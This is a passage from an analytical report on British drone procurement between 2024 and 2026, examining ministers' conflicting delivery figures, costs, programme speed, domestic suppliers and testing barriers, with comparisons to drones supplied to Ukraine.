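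Healey answered the wider charge of delay in November 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025), Cartlidge accused the government of cutting £2.6 billion from the front line that year. Healey told MPs that Cartlidge's figures were wrong, and that the government had added £5 billion to the defence budget in its first year and awarded over 1,000 major contracts. By the time of the DIP, the number of contracts had risen to 1,400. That rules out a freeze on all defence buying, but the contracts cover every kind of equipment, so the total is little guide to drone buying.

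There is good evidence that drone spending was delayed. Ministers put off spending decisions until the Strategic Defence Review, and then until a Defence Investment Plan that arrived more than six months late. The Army's small-drone programme, for example, had to wait for the review. But the MOD still spent roughly £150 million on buying uncrewed systems after the election, so calling the delay a freeze would overstate it.

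The claim that the Treasury was responsible rests on Cartlidge's word. He knew how the Treasury worked, but he had left government before the events he described. The £450 million figure does not show whether drone spending fell after the election, because the count begins in July 2024 and ministers gave no equivalent figure for the months before.

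## How to judge whether drones were delivered

Between March 2025 and April 2026, ministers gave Parliament figures for British drones that ranged from three to more than 8,000. The figures measured different things over different periods, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The MOD has withheld most of the detail that would show how they relate.

### The official counts

The lowest figure came from a narrow question. An MP asked how many military drones "in (a) logistics, (b) strike and (c) ISR [intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance] roles" the MOD had purchased since 5 July 2024. Eagle replied on 25 March 2025 that the MOD had ordered three ISR aircraft at the end of January, as an urgent requirement. The question excluded drones for training and electronic warfare. Because it covered only purchases, it also excluded drones that arrived after the election under older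 contracts.

The figure of three drones was soon out of date. On 5 June Eagle told MPs that the Army had procured 450 FPV drones and expected another 3,000 in August. In the September debate on drones, the Conservative MP Peter Fortune still said the government had bought only three since the election. Cartlidge later limited the claim to Labour's first financial year, according to Westminster Brief. Three is still too low if the Army ordered the 450 drones before April 2025.

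In December 2025 Pollard said the MOD had received over 1,500 uncrewed systems "over the last year". Twelve days later Carns, by then armed forces minister, spoke of buying up to 5,400 drones in 2024 and "up to 8,000 in 2026", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). In April 2026 Pollard put deliveries since July 2024 at over 8,000.

| Date of answer | Figure | What it measured |
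|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | 3 | Aircraft ordered since 5 July 2024, in three roles |
| 5 June 2025 | 450, with 3,000 more due in August | FPV drones procured for the Army |
| 3 December 2025 | Over 1,500 | Systems delivered "over the last year" |
| 15 December 2025 | Up to 5,400 in 2024 and 8,000 in 2026 | Purchases, with no recipient named |
| 15 April 2026 | Over 8,000 | Systems delivered since July 2024 |

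If 1,500 systems arrived in the year to December 2025, the other 6,500 or so must have arrived in the second half of 2024 or the first months of 2026. Carns's figure of 5,400 for 2024 suggests the earlier period. If all of those reached British forces after July 2024, only about 1,100 would be left for early 2026, and most of the 8,000 would probably have come from orders the Conservatives had placed.

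The Army's 3,000 FPV drones, however, may not have arrived in August 2025 as planned. If they had, Pollard would probably not have described the year's deliveries as "over 1,500". They may have come several months late and raised the total in early 2026. Or Pollard may have meant the financial year that ended in March 2025, before the drones were due, in which case his figure doesn't show whether they arrived on time.

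In January 2026, in response to MPs' questions, Carns refused to say how many of the 5,400 the MOD had bought after the election. In a separate answer, he refused to say what share was for British forces. Without those two numbers, nobody outside the ministry can tell which government deserves credit for most of the deliveries.

### Ordered, delivered and in service

A drone is ordered when the MOD signs a contract, and delivered when the MOD receives it. It may then sit in storage. It is in service only when a unit has the trained operators, spare parts and permissions to use it on operations.

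The 8,000 figure counts deliveries, so it doesn't show how many units could fight with drones. In the September 2025 debate, transcribed by Parallel Parliament, Cartlidge said that some drones were reaching the Army through drone sports, and that reservists had complained about the paperwork for flying a reconnaissance drone in training. Carns said in the same debate that the three services' drone qualifications were starting to diverge, which would make it harder to swap operators between services.

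Ministers usually justify withholding numbers by citing "adversary data aggregation", the risk that an enemy could piece together British strength from answers that are harmless on their own. This concern is reasonable for stocks of attack drones, but the MOD has applied the rule unevenly. Eagle gave the Army's FPV numbers in June 2025 but refused a month later to update her answer about the three aircraft. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026) gave exact quantities for three models of surveillance and training drone.

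George Allison, editor of the UK Defence Journal, reported that in April 2026 Pollard also refused to disclose the number of contracts and the share of spending that went to British industry. An enemy would learn little about the Army's stocks from British industry's share, but Parliament could use it to check one of the strategy's main promises.

### The comparison with Ukraine

The UK delivered about 95,000 drones to Ukraine between July 2024 and December 2025. That is almost 12 times the 8,000 that British forces had received by April 2026, and the real gap was probably wider because Ukraine's total stops four months earlier. Deliveries to Ukraine also sped up sharply, with more than 85,000 of the drones arriving between April and October 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain delivers more than 85000 drones to Ukraine*.

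The UK did not pay for all of the drones. It also places contracts on behalf of the International Fund for Ukraine and the Drone Capability Coalition, which pool money from several countries. Purchases by other buyers may also explain why DE&S counts only 55,000 deliveries to Ukraine since 2022.

Ukrainian and British forces have very different needs. Carns told MPs that 2,000 or 3,000 drones a day were flying on the Ukrainian front, with a peak of 6,000. At 3,000 a day, British forces' 8,000 drones would last less than three days. An army at peace can reuse most of its drones, and a large stockpile would soon be out of date, but it still needs enough to train with and a supplier that can produce many more in a crisis. The ratio of 12 to one is therefore a better guide to where the MOD put its effort than to how many drones British forces lack.

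### What the drones cost

The MOD has published enough to work out average prices for a few purchases. Eagle said in May 2025 that it had bought over 30,000 FPV drones for Ukraine for about £35 million. The September 2026 announcement covered two deals for the Army.

| Purchase | Quantity | Value | Average per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones for Ukraine | Over 30,000 | About £35 million | About £1,170 |
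| Small drones for the Army | 1,025 | £16 million | About £15,600 |
| Tekever AR5 surveillance drones for the Army | Up to 24 | Up to £400 million | About £16.7 million |

A surveillance drone has to fly repeatedly, while an FPV drone usually destroys itself on its first flight, so the 13-fold price difference does not show that the Army overpaid for its small drones. The £15,600 is also an average of three models. The Army is getting 670 Skydio X10s, which can be ready to fly in under a minute, 245 FOXE-NATO drones, which weigh less than 250g and carry infrared cameras, and 110 SONORA drones for training. The AR5 is an aircraft that carries up to 50kg of cameras and sensors, and its price may include ground equipment and support.

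An average price for the whole 8,000 isn't meaningful either. Dividing the MOD's procurement spending of roughly £150 million by 8,000 gives £18,750 each, but some of the systems delivered after July 2024 may have been paid for earlier, and some of the spending may be for drones that have yet to arrive. The mix of drones matters even more. A single large aircraft can cost more than thousands of small ones, so a handful of purchases would change the average greatly. If all 8,000 were FPV drones at the price paid for Ukraine's, they would have cost about £9 million, leaving over £140 million for something else.

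### Speed on three programmes

The strategy was mainly about speed, so the best measure is the time from stating a requirement to having the drone in service. Ministers tend to announce times that cover only part of that period.

**StormShroud**, the RAF's electronic warfare drone, is the government's favourite example. Eagle cited it in 2025 as evidence that the MOD was adapting how it buys, Craig Langford reported for the UK Defence Journal. The RAF unveiled it in May 2025, according to Shephard's *UK bets big on drone investment*. DE&S's six-month delivery figure doesn't cover entry into service, which was still on the government's list of tasks 13 months after the unveiling. Cartlidge asked how many AR3s, the Tekever aircraft on which StormShroud is based, the MOD had bought since the election. Pollard refused to say, in an answer reproduced by Battle Updates, so outsiders can't check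 the size of the fleet.

**Corvus** is the Army's project to replace Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone in use since 2014. The MOD announced the contract for Tekever's AR5 on 16 September 2026, with an initial order for six and up to 24 by 2029. Counting only from the contract, the full fleet could take more than two or three years to arrive. That would be well within the Integrated Procurement Model's five-year limit for platforms, but it is slow for a drone that Ukraine had already used against Russia, although Tekever has to build the aircraft at a new factory in Swindon.

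**RAPSTONE**, an Army programme, has its own target of getting new equipment from industry to the front line within 24 months. It also aims to double the Army's fighting power by 2027, which is much harder to measure. The 1,025 small drones are part of RAPSTONE, and their delivery was nearly complete by September 2026. The MOD did not say when it ordered them, so the announcement doesn't show whether the programme met its 24-month target.

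The next RAPSTONE purchase will be a better test of delivery. On 17 November 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Army buys hundreds more drones and electronic warfare kit* (2026) announced £25 million of equipment for British forces protecting Estonia. The package includes hundreds of FPV and one-way attack drones, and twice as many surveillance drones as before. The money also pays for jammers, camouflage, shotguns and light vehicles, so the price per drone can't be calculated from the total. The 4th Light Brigade is due to have everything by April 2027.

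If the Army meets that date, it will have taken about nine months from the publication of the DIP, which supplied the money, and five from the announcement. That would be far quicker than 24 months, though an order for "additional" drones is easier to fill than one for a new design. The wording also leaves some doubt about how far the purchase had progressed. The ministry's headline described the Army as buying the drones, while Forces News' *Army boosts Nato defences with hundreds of new drones* reported that officials had approved the funding.

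| Programme | Known starting point | Latest known position | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| StormShroud | Unveiled May 2025 | Entry into service still listed as a task in June 2026 | 13 months, still incomplete |
| Corvus | Contract announced September 2026 | Up to 24 aircraft due by 2029 | At least two years for the full fleet |
| RAPSTONE, November 2026 purchase | Funding published June 2026 | Due with the brigade by April 2027 | About nine months, if on time |

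All three intervals start after the date of the original requirement, so they understate the full time. On this evidence, the MOD can buy small drones quickly once it has the money, but it has not yet shown that it can buy larger ones as quickly.

### British suppliers

In April 2026 Pollard said the MOD worked with over 60 companies to deliver drones, 17 of them British. British firms therefore made up at most 28% of suppliers, though their share of the money could be much higher or lower. In December 2025 Carns had refused to say what percentage of the drones planned for 2026 would come from British companies. He would say only that British companies had made "a significant proportion" of the drones for Ukraine that year.

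A drone bought from a UK-based company may also not be a British design. The MOD described the three suppliers of the Army's small drones as UK-based small and medium-sized companies, but about two-thirds of the order are Skydio X10s, an American design supplied by Marlborough Communications in Surrey. The deal had created just over 30 jobs by September 2026. The AR5 contract should do more for British production, since Tekever plans to build the aircraft in Swindon and expects the work to help support over 1,000 jobs by 2030.

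Evolve Dynamics, the Hampshire company that makes the FOXE-NATO, fits the strategy's aims more closely. Its chief executive, Tom Redman, said in published evidence to a parliamentary committee that the company had teams in both the UK and Ukraine and learned directly from the front line. The company was also supplying surveillance drones to programmes in the Army, Navy and RAF.

Orders of this size may be too small to build an industry. The three suppliers shared £16 million, an average of just over £5 million each. RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026), a comment on Western arms production in general, said that large drone contracts "are not coming through" and that this made it harder for companies to expand.

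### Testing in the UK

Companies still struggled to test their drones in Britain almost two years after the strategy. In December 2025 the Labour MP Fred Thomas told the Commons that the barriers were "stifling". He listed five regulators that oversee uncrewed systems, including the civil and military aviation authorities, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and Ofcom, which manages radio frequencies. Rebecca Smith, a Conservative, said that makers of autonomous boats near Plymouth could not get licences to put them on the water because of the coastguard agency's code for workboats.

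Carns accepted the criticism. He said testing at sea and in the air was "full of regulatory issues and hurdles" and promised to "double down" on them over the next 12 months. He was relying on the Uncrewed Systems Centre to help, but it opened four months late.

There had been some progress on testing and licensing. Cartlidge had heard from a senior officer that a range in the Outer Hebrides would test attack drones with dummy warheads, and the coastguard agency had licensed at least one large uncrewed vessel, the Pioneer, made by ACUA Ocean.

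Companies have a commercial interest in looser rules. Richard Drake, head of the British arm of the American weapons maker Anduril, said it would be a problem if firms could not test their products well enough in the UK. Drone Wars UK called this lobbying. Drake may still be right, because MPs from both main parties and the minister responsible described the same obstacles. But some of the rules protect other aircraft, ships and people on the ground, so a shorter wait for permission would be better evidence of progress than fewer rules.

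### Verdicts on delivery

Cartlidge's main criticism is that the MOD buys quickly for Ukraine and slowly for its own forces, a contrast he describes as a "parallel universe". In his best example, he told MPs in September 2025 that the Army still used a jamming box from the war in Afghanistan, while a British company was supplying Ukraine with up-to-date devices that saved lives. The delivery figures support him on the size of the gap.

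He launched the strategy and now speaks on defence for the opposition, so he is not a neutral judge. He pointed out that his procurement reforms had been in force for only about a month when the government called the election. But the war had lasted more than two years by then. Carns told the Commons that British forces had an "exceptionally limited" set of drones when he left the military to enter politics, despite two years of watching the war.

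Carns also defended the slower pace. He said Ukraine had begun with hundreds of companies and a confusing range of drones, then narrowed them to a set number of designs for mass production. He wanted Britain to avoid the first stage by agreeing common software before buying at scale. His concern had some basis, as Janes found each of the three services "going its own way" on drones. Still, Carns wanted soldiers to take ten drones to the range and use them up like ammunition, which is close to Cartlidge's idea of a training order.

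By November 2026 Carns had left the government and sounded more like its critics. He warned that the country was falling dangerously behind (PoliticsHome, *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns*, 2026). His change of tone carries some weight because he had seen the MOD's buying from the inside and no longer had to defend the government's record. The next day Martin (2026), in *Drones Have Changed The Face Of Warfare*, asked whether internal battles at the MOD were holding up progress.

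Shephard's *UK air focus* ranked the UK's market for military drone aircraft as the third most valuable in Europe in July 2026, at $10.46 billion. But Shephard judged that the UK was underinvesting for the size of its economy, especially compared with the Baltic states and eastern Europe. The valuation includes forecast purchases, so the UK could rank high even if few drones had reached British units.

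Drone Wars UK rejects the assumption that more drones would be better. In *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, the group argues that jamming causes thousands of drones in Ukraine to crash or disappear, and that manufacturers often overstate what new weapons can do. The group later called the sums in the DIP "eye-watering".

Jamming is a valid concern. Helen Maguire, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the September debate that Russian interference had stopped as many as 60% to 80% of drones before they reached their targets. At that rate, only 600 to 1,200 of the Army's 3,000 FPV drones would get through. But drones still cause most front-line casualties in Ukraine, according to Carns, so heavy losses are a stronger argument for buying cheap drones and upgrading them often than for doing without them.
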